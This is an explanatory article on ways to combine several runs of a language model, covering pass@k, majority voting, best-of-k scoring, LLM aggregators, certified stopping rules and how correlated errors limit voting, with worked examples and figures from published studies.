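# Combining several attempts by a language model: when majority voting, best-of-k selection and an LLM judge each work

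## What are the ways to combine several attempts at a task?

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text one small piece at a time and normally picks each piece partly by chance, so the same model can solve a problem on one run and fail on the next. Researchers and developers therefore run the model several times on one task and combine the outputs into a single answer. Some count which answer came up most often. Others score each output and keep the top one, or give all the outputs to another model, which picks a winner or writes its own answer.

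An *attempt* is one complete run of a model on a task, without access to the other runs, and *k* is the number of attempts at one task (many papers write N). An *agent* is a model that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line, and a single attempt by an agent may take hundreds of steps. An attempt's *log* is the full record of its reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and final answer.

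Commercial products already use similar methods. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 in a setting that uses "parallel test time compute", meaning extra computation run in parallel while the model is answering. The "ultra" setting of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) runs four agents in parallel by default, and xAI offers a multi-agent version of Grok 4.20 that gathers information, cross-checks it and writes one answer. The agents in these last two products may divide the work, so they are not strictly separate attempts.

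### Why the same model gives different answers

At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the software draws one of these tokens. Raising a setting called *temperature* makes unlikely tokens come up more often. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which ought to remove all randomness.

In practice, a model's output can vary between runs even at temperature 0. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests, and collected 60,000 logs. At temperature 0, one agent solved 19.8% of the tasks on its worst run and 25.2% on its best. Rounding in the arithmetic, the hardware, and the way a server batches requests can each change which of two almost equally likely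 tokens the model picks, and every later token depends on the ones before it. Two logs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

### What one accuracy figure hides

Most benchmark scores come from one run per task, so they don't show how much an agent would gain from extra attempts. Suppose two agents both score 50%. One solves the same half of the tasks every time, and the other has an even chance of solving each task. Extra attempts would greatly help the second agent but not the first.

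Real agents fall somewhere in between. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computer interfaces, GPT-5 mini attempted 278 tasks twice and passed 52.5% each time. But 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome, with 24 newly solved and 24 newly failed. Scores on a single task can also vary widely between runs. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another.

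*Pass@1* is the average success rate of a single attempt, and *pass@k* is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts is correct. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9%, while all five attempts succeeded on only 15.5% of tasks. The choice of combining rule matters most on the tasks where some of the five attempts were right and others wrong, which made up about 37% of the total (52.9% minus 15.5%).

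For a single task the arithmetic is short. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A benchmark is an average of such curves, and the average has a different shape. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, give three programming problems on which one attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Putting those rates into the formula gives the following:

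| | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| p = 0.17 | 17% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| p = 0.005 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| Average of the three | 36% | 63% | 80% |
| Three tasks that all have the average rate, p = 0.358 | 36% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The last two rows have the same pass@1 but very different pass@10. The failure probability (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p for k above 1, so for a given pass@1, spreading the difficulty unevenly always raises the average failure rate. The easy problem is almost certain to be solved within a few attempts, so further attempts add little there, and the hard problem is still likely to be unsolved.

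Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how this affects the curve at large k. On 128 competition-mathematics problems, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with k, as the formula predicts, but the failure rate over the whole set fell only as a power of k. They trace the slower decline to the few problems with p close to zero. If the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average failure rate after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), so cutting failures tenfold takes roughly ten times as many attempts. By comparison, each extra attempt on a single task with p = 0.5 halves the chance of failure.

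The Codex paper estimates pass@k by making n attempts, with n at least k, counting the c correct ones, and computing 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all wrong. With three correct out of ten and k = 5, the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Putting the observed rate of 0.3 into the single-task formula instead gives 83%, and this method underestimates pass@k on average. The best temperature also depends on k. For one mid-sized Codex model it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied and only one of them has to be correct.

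Pass@k is the accuracy a user would get by always recognising a correct attempt when there is one. Users who can't do this need a rule for choosing an answer from the attempts, and they can't count on reaching that accuracy.

### Votes, scores and readers

*Majority voting* returns the most frequent final answer, even if it has less than half the votes. It is also called self-consistency, a name from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). They sampled 40 worked solutions per question and counted only the final answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5%, for a single solution written at temperature 0, to 74.4%. They hypothesized that sound reasoning tends to lead to the same answer and faulty reasoning to different ones, which is often but not always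 true. The method needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it doesn't work for essays, which are all worded differently.

*Best-of-k* scores each attempt separately and returns the one with the highest score. The *scorer* can be a set of tests, a proof checker, a trained reward model, or the model's own stated confidence. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), the paper that introduced GSM8K, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a scorer for mathematics. They had a model write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions and returned the one that the verifier ranked highest. This helped about as much as using a model 30 times the size.

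The success of best-of-k selection depends heavily on the scorer. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of its benchmark problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, picking the one to which the model assigned the highest average token probability raised this to 44.5%, and picking one that passed the benchmark's unit tests raised it to 77.5%.

The third rule uses an *aggregator*, a language model that reads several attempts and produces one final output. An aggregator that only chooses among them is a kind of *LLM judge*, a language model that assesses or compares attempts. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) pasted eight responses into one prompt and asked the model which was most consistent with the rest. On GSM8K, this was about as accurate as an ordinary vote (90.2% against 90.4%). Unlike an ordinary vote, the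 method also works on free-form text. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised the share of truthful answers from 62.1% for a single response to 67.7%.

An aggregator can either select an existing attempt or synthesize a new answer. In *selection*, it returns one of the attempts unchanged, as voting, best-of-k and Chen and Aksitov's aggregator all do. Selection always fails when every attempt is wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed pass@k. In *synthesis*, the aggregator writes a new answer using material from several attempts. This can succeed even when every attempt is wrong, for example by joining the sound first half of one attempt to the sound second half of another, but it can also produce a wrong answer when every attempt was right.

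Voting and scoring can also be combined. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes weighted majority voting, which adds up the scores of the attempts that gave each answer and returns the answer with the largest total.

### Eight attempts at one problem

An invented example shows how much the rules' answers can differ. A hall has seven rows of six seats, and a band of two players takes over the whole front row. How many seats are left for the audience? The correct answer is 36. A model attempts the question eight times, and a scorer rates each attempt between 0 and 1.

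| Attempts | Working | Answer | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 7 × 6, with no mention of the band | 42 | 0.62, 0.60, 0.58, 0.55 |
| 5 to 7 | 7 × 6 − 6 | 36 | 0.88, 0.85, 0.81 |
| 8 | 7 × 6 − 2 | 40 | 0.93 |

The vote is four to three to one, and majority voting returns 42.

Best-of-k returns 40, the wrong answer from attempt 8. The scorer is reasonably good, as it rates all three correct attempts above all four that answered 42. But it overrates attempt 8, which uses every number in the question and looks thorough. One overrated attempt is enough to produce a wrong answer, because best-of-k returns the attempt with the highest score.

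An aggregator that reads the working can see that attempts 1 to 4 all make the same mistake of ignoring the sentence about the band. It then has to decide whether the band takes two seats or a row from the audience, which it can work out from the question, and it returns 36. Reading the working doesn't guarantee the right answer, because the aggregator could also have returned 42 on the grounds that four attempts agreed on it. Weighted voting also happens to get this one right, with a total of 2.54 for 36 and 2.35 for 42.

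### Two ways to fail

In the example, two of the rules failed to return a correct attempt even though there was one. When no attempt is correct, even a perfect selector fails. If the true success rate on the seating problem is 3/8, the probability that all eight attempts are wrong is (5/8)^8, or about 2%.

Any rule that selects one of the attempts can fail in only two ways: no attempt is correct, or at least one is correct but the rule selects a wrong one. The first happens on a share of tasks equal to 1 − pass@k, and the second on a share equal to pass@k minus the rule's accuracy. More attempts reduce the first share but do not by themselves reduce the second, and may well increase it.

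Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, prove a bound in which the two cases appear as separate terms. Their rule is a knockout tournament: an LLM compares the attempts in pairs, m times per pair, and the attempt that wins more of the comparisons goes through. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability at least p, and the LLM prefers a correct attempt to an incorrect one with probability at least q, where q is above one half. Then the chance of a wrong final output is at most

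(1 − p)^k + ⌈log₂ k⌉ · e^(−2m(q − 1/2)²).

The first term covers the case where no attempt is correct, and the second covers the case where a correct attempt loses in one of the ⌈log₂ k⌉ rounds. Raising k shrinks the first term but slightly increases the second, which only more or better comparisons can reduce.

The main lesson of *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) is that failures to select a correct attempt can far outnumber failures to produce one. The paper reports experiments with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. It calls pass@k *coverage*, and the ability to pick out the correct attempts *precision*. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model of that year, coverage on 128 competition-mathematics problems rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. Of the three selection rules tested (majority voting, best-of-k with a reward model, and a weighted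 vote), the one that gained most over that range rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. At 100 attempts, that rule failed on 17% of the problems because no attempt was correct, and on 42% because it returned a wrong attempt when a correct one was available. At 10,000 attempts, the figures were under 2% and 57%, so the extra attempts had almost entirely replaced failures of the first kind with failures of the second.

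Coding results looked much better. On SWE-bench Lite, another set of real software issues, the share solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. But an issue counted as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's grading tests, which a programmer fixing a new bug does not have.

The mathematics results came out this way because correct answers were often present but rare, making up 1% of attempts or fewer on some problems. Brown and colleagues checked by hand the reasoning in 105 attempts that reached correct answers to GSM8K problems and found it sound in over 90% of them, so these were mostly not lucky guesses. On problems that the model solved at most a tenth of the time, the reasoning was sound in 11 of 15 attempts, and three of the other four were for a problem whose official answer was wrong. A careful enough reader could therefore have found correct attempts that a majority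 vote would miss, since an answer that appears once in a hundred attempts loses to any wrong answer that appears twice.

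## When is the most common answer the right one?

Suppose a model answers the same question many times independently. Each possible answer has a fixed probability, and its share of the votes approaches that probability as the attempts accumulate. With enough attempts, the vote returns the model's most likely answer, so majority voting succeeds if that answer is correct. If it is wrong, more attempts make the wrong result more certain, even though the correct answer may keep turning up. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls voting a "mode amplifier", because "mode" is the statistical term for the most common value.

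### Two possible answers

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the simplest case in 1785, for juries. Suppose that a question has only two possible answers, that each attempt is correct with probability p, and that k is odd, so that there are no ties. The vote is right when more than half of the attempts are right, and the probability of this is the sum of

C(k, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(k − j)

over every whole number j from (k + 1)/2 to k.

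| | k = 1 | k = 11 | k = 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6 | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| p = 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| p = 0.4 | 40% | 25% | 2% |

Majority voting over eleven attempts raises accuracy by 15 percentage points when a model is right 60% of the time, but lowers it by the same amount when the model is right 40% of the time.

### Scattered errors and repeated errors

Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the correct one can win with less than half the votes if it gets more than any single wrong answer.

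Pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, can't show whether majority voting will help, because that also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 35% of attempts. If the other 65% are spread over thirteen wrong answers, with 5% each, a vote over many attempts will almost certainly pick the correct answer. If 40% of attempts instead give the same wrong answer and the remaining 25% are scattered, the vote will almost certainly pick that wrong answer.

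*Which Answers Agree?* (2026) points out that a list of which attempts were right and which were wrong is not enough to predict whether majority voting will succeed. If four of nine attempts are correct and the other five all give the same wrong answer, the vote fails by five to four. If the five wrong attempts split three to two, the correct answer wins with four votes. Predicting the accuracy of voting from old logs therefore requires the answers themselves, or at least a count of how many attempts gave each one.

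Voting can be much more accurate when a model's errors are scattered across different answers. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, at each of 500 competition-mathematics problems. The model was right on more than half of its attempts for only 20% of the problems, so Condorcet's two-answer rule would predict a long-run voting accuracy of 20%. Voting reached 45%, because on many other problems the correct answer was still more common than any one error. Accuracy levelled off by about 64 attempts per problem. At least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems, so on 43% the correct answer appeared but was not the most common.

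A model's wrong answers may match each other more often when it reasons at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of the same models on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. This hurt majority voting less than one might expect, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which the spread of answers could decide the result.

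### How many attempts a vote needs

A vote needs enough attempts to separate the most likely answer from the runner-up. Let d be the difference between the probability of the leading answer and that of one rival. Score each attempt +1 if it gives the leading answer, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise. The average score is d, and the leader fails to beat the rival only if the k scores add up to zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent, bounded numbers strays from its expected value, then gives

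probability that the leader fails to beat the rival ≤ exp(−k·d²/2).

To push this below 5%, k must be at least 2·ln(20)/d², or roughly 6/d². A gap of d = 0.3 requires about 67 attempts, and a gap of d = 0.1 requires about 600.

When there are several rivals, the total risk is at most the sum of the risks from each, so *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) multiplies the bound by the number of rivals. In the example with thirteen scattered errors, where d is 0.3, this raises the number of attempts required from 67 to 124.

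These figures are guarantees, and they are usually pessimistic. For two answers at 60% and 40%, Hoeffding's bound asks for 150 attempts, while Condorcet's exact formula shows that fewer than 70 are enough. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also prove a bound that uses the two probabilities and not just the gap between them:

(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)^k,

where p₁ belongs to the leader and p₂ to the rival. For a leader at 35% and a rival at 5%, it cuts the requirement for beating that one rival from 67 attempts to 21. Most attempts go to neither answer, so there is less noise in the difference between their counts.

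All of this applies equally when the leading answer is wrong. The formulas then limit the chance that the correct answer wins.

### Losses behind a rising average

A benchmark mixes questions whose most common answer is right with questions whose most common answer is wrong, so voting can raise the average score while lowering accuracy on many questions. Suppose a benchmark has ten questions. On six of them the model is right 70% of the time, and on the other four it is right 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time. A single attempt scores 54% on average. Voting over many attempts gets the first six right and the last four wrong, which raises the score to 60% but cuts the chance of a correct answer on the last four from 30% to almost zero.

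The average can also rise and then fall as k grows. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 45% of the time on the other half. A single attempt scores 67.5%. A majority vote over five attempts scores about 70%, because accuracy rises quickly on the easy questions and falls slowly on the hard ones. With 101 attempts, the score drops to about 58%, because accuracy on the easy questions has stopped rising while accuracy on the hard ones has kept falling.

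Majority voting can lower accuracy on most of a benchmark's questions and still raise the average. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each model attempted each question at least 64 times, and for each question Bahuguna compared the accuracy of one attempt with the expected accuracy of a vote over 64. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points. Bahuguna formed the hypotheses on 47 questions and fixed them before analysing the other 151, where voting lowered accuracy about as often.

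The two percentages sound worse than they are because they count any drop in accuracy. If the model gets a question right on 5% of attempts and voting takes that to zero, the question counts as a loss, although a user would nearly always have got a wrong answer anyway. Llama also scored barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. Neither model is a reasoning model, so the rates for current models could be quite different. Bahuguna tried to test three reasoning models but could not get usable results on the available budget.

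The obvious remedy is to vote only on the questions where voting helps. Someone who knew the correct answers, and used them to pick the best number of attempts for each question, would have reached 48.6% with Qwen and 44.0% with Llama (a few points of which Bahuguna puts down to choosing and scoring on the same attempts). Bahuguna tried two rules, or *gates*, that don't need the correct answers:

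- The agreement gate makes eight attempts and returns their most common answer if at least six agree. Otherwise it votes over 64.
- The entropy gate makes four attempts and stops there if the model's token probabilities were concentrated on few options, on average over the whole text. Otherwise it too votes over 64.

Neither did noticeably better than always voting over 64 attempts. The agreement gate scored 36.8% and 31.2%, about 0.1 percentage points below plain voting, but used only 63% and 71% of the attempts.

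Agreement was a poor sign of correctness. On the questions where at least three quarters of the attempts agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama's most common answer was right less often on these questions than on those with the least agreement, and Bahuguna has no explanation for this. The entropy gate failed because it averaged over a whole solution of about 600 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so it mostly measured how predictable the prose was. Measuring Qwen's confidence at the answer doesn't look promising either, because even attempts that disagreed with the majority typically gave their answer a probability hundreds of millions of times that of the next option.

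### When to stop voting

Agreement is much better at showing whether further votes would change the result, and several methods use it to save computation.

*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) proposes a stopping rule that approximates majority voting with unlimited attempts, which the paper calls best-of-∞ even though it is a vote rather than best-of-k selection. After each attempt, the rule computes a *Bayes factor*, which is how well the votes so far fit the hypothesis that the current leader is the model's most likely answer, divided by how well they fit the hypothesis that it is not. The calculation reserves some probability for answers that have not appeared yet. Sampling stops when the factor passes a chosen threshold or the attempts reach a maximum. With the paper's settings, three matching answers in a row give a factor of about 89 and a three-to-one split gives about 8,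 so sampling can stop after a few attempts on an easy question and continue on a contested one. On mathematics and science benchmarks, the rule matched the accuracy of voting over a fixed number of attempts while using substantially fewer.

Komiyama and colleagues also draw the attempts from several models, which can change the most likely answer. Suppose model A gives the correct answer 45% of the time and the wrong answer X 50% of the time. Model B gives the correct answer 30% of the time, X 10% of the time and another wrong answer, Y, 40% of the time. With many attempts, majority voting picks X for model A alone and Y for model B alone. If half the attempts come from each model, the correct answer becomes the most likely at 37.5%, compared with 30% for X and 20% for Y. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the accuracy of majority voting in the limit of many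 attempts was 90.0% for one model, 73.0% for a weaker one and 93.3% for the best mixture of the two. That set has only 30 problems, so the gain over the better model is one problem.

The *martingale majority certificate* of Cordero-Encinar and Duncan gives a firmer guarantee. Checking the vote after every attempt and stopping as soon as the lead looks convincing is risky, because a lucky streak can put the wrong answer ahead. The certificate avoids this by treating the vote as a series of bets. A program starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets that the next attempt will favour the current leader over the runner-up. In a simple version, the money grows by half when the leader gets the vote and halves when the runner-up does. If the leader isn't truly more likely than the runner-up, these bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches twenty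 times its starting value is at most 5%, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The program can therefore check the stake after every vote without weakening the guarantee. In this version, eight votes in a row for the leader multiply the stake by more than twenty.

A second series of bets tests the leader against all the answers below the runner-up combined, to rule out a rival among them. Sampling stops only when both tests succeed. The second test can be too strict. In the earlier example, the correct answer has 35% and thirteen errors have 5% each, so the twelve errors below the runner-up add up to 60% and the basic version would never stop. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also describe a version that tests more of the runners-up one by one.

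*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer rule that handles scattered answers. It tests an answer chosen in advance, which must be convincingly ahead of the runner-up and more likely than any answer that has not appeared yet could plausibly be. The number of attempts it needs doesn't depend on how many different answers the model might give, but still grows roughly as 1/d². Ota and colleagues prove that no rule with the same guarantee can do much better in general.

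These rules certify that an answer is the model's most likely one, not that it is correct, and they do so only if the attempts are independent. When several attempts continue from the same opening piece of reasoning, a certificate may hold only for continuations of that piece, and the most likely answer across fresh attempts could be different. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) draws this distinction.

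### Passing votes to similar attempts

An ordinary vote ignores how each attempt reached its answer. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, use some of this information without asking a model to judge the reasoning. Their method borrows from liquid democracy, a system in which voters may hand their votes to other people, and it works as follows:

1. A model makes 128 attempts at a question, and a program divides them into 16 groups of eight. Each group backs its own most common answer.
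2. A group whose members mostly agree keeps most of its vote for that answer. A divided group gives most of its vote away, chiefly to groups with similar reasoning. To measure similarity, the program uses an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. Groups that receive votes keep a part and pass on the rest in the same way, until every vote has settled on an answer.

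On one philosophy question, ten groups backed a wrong answer and six backed the right one. The ten had reached their answer by largely unrelated reasoning, while the six had reasoned alike. The ten groups gave over half of the votes they transferred to the six, and the correct answer won 8.94 to 7.06.

Sakai and colleagues derive a condition for such reversals, in a simplified model where all groups on the same side behave alike. For each side, let r be the amount of vote its groups give away divided by the amount they keep, and let λ be the share of the given-away vote that crosses to the other side. With n groups in total, the minority wins if

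n · (r₁λ₁ − r₂λ₂) > the majority's lead in groups,

where 1 marks the majority and 2 the minority. In the philosophy example the left side is 5.43 and the lead is 4. It was a narrow thing: had the minority sent about four more percentage points of its given-away votes back across, the majority would have won. On questions with a real contest, the condition predicted the winner 96.5% of the time.

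Delegation improved accuracy only slightly. On 12,032 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Qwen3-1.7B scored 42.2% with delegation and 40.7% with a plain vote among the 16 groups. A rule that always picked a correct group when there was one would have scored 44.7%. Some of the improvement may come from breaking ties, since the plain vote counted every tie as an error. The condition also doesn't depend on which answer is correct. On an engineering question with seven groups on each side, the groups that backed the wrong answer were more united, and delegation chose their answer.

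### Answers that do not match as text

Every method so far requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a problem are correct, but half of these give the answer as 1/2 and the others as 0.5. Comparing the answers as text gives each form 25% of the vote, so a wrong answer with 35% wins. Converting numbers to a standard form solves this case, but it doesn't help when the answers are programs, because two correct programs may have hardly a line in common.

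*Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) compares programs by what they do. A model writes 50 programs for a task and then a set of test inputs. To vary the inputs, it first lists ten kinds, such as an empty list or a list of negative numbers, and then writes five examples of each. The method runs every program on every input and groups programs that behave identically on all 50 inputs, including any errors they raise. It then picks the largest group, preferring groups that ran without errors, and returns the shortest program in it.

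The choice of inputs matters because a vote can only separate programs that behave differently on at least one of them. For example, a function meant to return the largest number in a list might wrongly start its running maximum at zero. It would give correct results for most lists but fail when every number is negative. If none of the inputs is an all-negative list, the faulty programs are grouped with the correct ones. With one mid-sized Gemini model, accuracy on a set of short Python tasks was 97.2% with the varied inputs and 86.6% with only the examples from the task description. Changing the voting rule with the same inputs moved accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

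Across 18 combinations of model, reasoning setting and benchmark, the best semantic voting methods beat an older form of voting on program outputs by 19 to 52 points. Most of that margin is due to a weakness in the older method, which throws out any program that raises an error on even one generated input, including correct programs given an input they were never meant to handle. Returning the first program with valid syntax is a fairer baseline. On the first of the two benchmarks, this baseline scored between 90.9% and 97.0%, and semantic voting ranged from 1.2 points worse to 1.8 points better. On the second, semantic voting ranged from 1.9 points worse to 0.6 points better.

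Jiang and colleagues found that none of the 50 programs was correct on 2.8% of tasks on one benchmark and 3.9% on the other. On another 1.8% and 2.7%, at least one program was correct but was not selected. The larger problem was therefore producing a correct program, unlike in the mathematics experiments of Brown and colleagues. The 119 selection failures over the 18 combinations occurred on only 52 different tasks, so they were not random. In 88 of the 119, a single program written at temperature 0 was correct although the most common behaviour among the 50 was not.

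For short written answers, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, replace counting with distance. Their method turns each final answer into an embedding, scales it to length 1 to give a vector uᵢ, and takes the average of all the vectors as the centre:

c = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k)/k.

It returns the answer whose vector is closest to c. Other versions give some answers more weight in the average, such as those to which the model assigned a higher probability.

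One physics question shows the benefit. Six of the ten attempts gave the correct frequency, γB, but in different forms, such as "gamma\*B" and "γB", some with stray remarks attached. No two of the ten answers matched exactly, so an ordinary vote produced a ten-way tie. The six correct answers had similar embeddings, so the centre fell among them and the method returned one of them.

With ten attempts per question, the equal-weight version raised average accuracy over five benchmarks from 51.6% to 57.0% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 53.6% to 56.7% for Llama3.2-3B. The gain was about one point for a larger commercial model on four benchmarks. Part of the improvement on the small models may come from handling untidy output. Qwen gained 13 points on GSM8K, where the answers are plain numbers that careful extraction should match, but this only equaled its accuracy with a single attempt at temperature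 0. Llama's 56.7% was below the 58.3% it scored with one attempt at temperature 0.

The method has much the same weakness as a vote. Nguyen and colleagues show that if the answers form two equally tight clusters, the equal-weight version favours the correct cluster only when it contains more than half of the answers. Similar wrong answers pull the centre towards themselves even when their wording differs. Embeddings can also blur important distinctions, and may well place "x is greater than 2" close to "x is less than 2".

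## What happens when the attempts share the same mistakes?

The formulas for majority voting assume that the attempts are independent. When a model attempts the same question twice, each run draws its own random tokens, so a failure on the first run doesn't make the second more likely to fail. The attempts are therefore independent *given the question*, which is all the formulas need to predict the outcome of a vote on that question. But if we pick a question at random from a benchmark and know only that the first run failed, the question is probably hard, so the second run is more likely to fail too.

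*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two voters and two possible answers. Both voters always get the same 70% of the questions right and guess on the other 30%, so each is right 85% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 72% of the questions (0.85²). Instead, both are right on 77.5%, because all the errors fall among the same 30%. The *correlation* between their errors is 0.41, on a scale where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the voters always fail together. Adding more voters of this kind would not raise accuracy above 85%, because the majority would still be right only half the time on the questions where they all guess.

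### A limit that more votes cannot remove

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves a general limit for questions with two possible answers. Let S stand for everything that the voters have in common. This includes the question, and it may include a misleading prompt, a mistake in shared training data or a web page that they all read. For any fixed S, the voters are independent and each is correct with some probability p(S). As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches

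P(p(S) < 1/2),

which is the probability that the shared factor pushes accuracy below one half. (The theorem assumes that p(S) is never exactly one half.)

The proof first fixes S, so that Condorcet's theorem applies. A large enough vote is then almost certainly right if p(S) is above one half and almost certainly wrong if it is below. Averaged over S, the probability that the vote is wrong therefore approaches the probability that p(S) is below one half as the number of attempts grows.

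Repeated runs of one model share only the question, so the bad values are the questions that the model usually gets wrong. This is the same as the most-likely-answer condition. The theorem also covers different models that share a misconception. If the shared factor makes some questions harder but never pushes accuracy below one half, the error rate has no floor, and correlation only means that the vote needs more attempts.

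### How many votes a group is worth

A common way to summarise correlation is the *effective number of voters*. Suppose that k voters are each correct with probability p, and that the errors of any two have correlation c. The share of correct votes then has variance

p(1 − p) · (1 + (k − 1)c)/k.

For independent voters, c is 0 and the variance is p(1 − p)/k. The correlated group's vote share therefore varies as much as that of

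k/(1 + (k − 1)c)

independent voters. Twenty voters with c = 0.2 count as 20/4.8, or about 4. As k grows, the figure approaches 1/c, so with this correlation no number of voters counts as more than 5.

The formula describes only the spread of the vote share, not the accuracy of the vote. Two invented benchmarks, each with 18 two-answer questions, show the difference:

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
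|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 10, each with p = 0.96 | 15, each with p = 0.88 |
| Harder questions | 8, each with p = 0.6 | 3, each with p = 0.4 |
| Accuracy of one attempt | 80% | 80% |
| Correlation between attempts | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy of a vote over very many attempts | 100% | 83% |

The effective number of independent voters is the same on both benchmarks and never exceeds 5. Five independent voters, each right 80% of the time, would be right 94% of the time by majority vote. Voting scores above 94% on A and below it on B, because only B has questions that the model usually gets wrong.

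*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effective number for nine models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli took the majority label of 100 people as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent voters. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation where the models kept their own error patterns but failed independently, the majority vote was right about 94% of the time.

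Ambiguity in the items explains little of this result. Some of the items are ambiguous to people, so an answer that differs from the majority label isn't always a clear mistake. But the effective number was still only 2.7 on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

### Agreement as a sign of correctness

When attempts share the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Kohli's nine models all gave the same label on 319 items, and 9% of those labels were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

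Bahuguna found that agreement was a poor guide to correctness in two small models, and larger ones can have the same problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers by three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected the answers, each putting every assigned question to a model 50 times. Higher agreement went with higher accuracy in every comparison, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

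The largest model gave the most consistent answers, but their agreement was among the least informative about whether they were correct. On GPQA, at least 80% of its 50 answers matched in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those, or 37% of all cases. GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those. Its majority answers were also slightly more accurate overall (52% against 48%).

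Many of these errors recurred across different prompts. Participants wrote their own prompts, yet on 28% of the GPQA questions, nearly all of the largest model's attempts gave the same answer and most were wrong for every participant who tried the question. Ding also compared this model, GPT-4.1, with three Claude models on 46 of the questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both got wrong, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 10 of 14. About a third would match by chance. Claude Opus 4.7 matched GPT-4.1 on 6 of 12, which could be due to chance.

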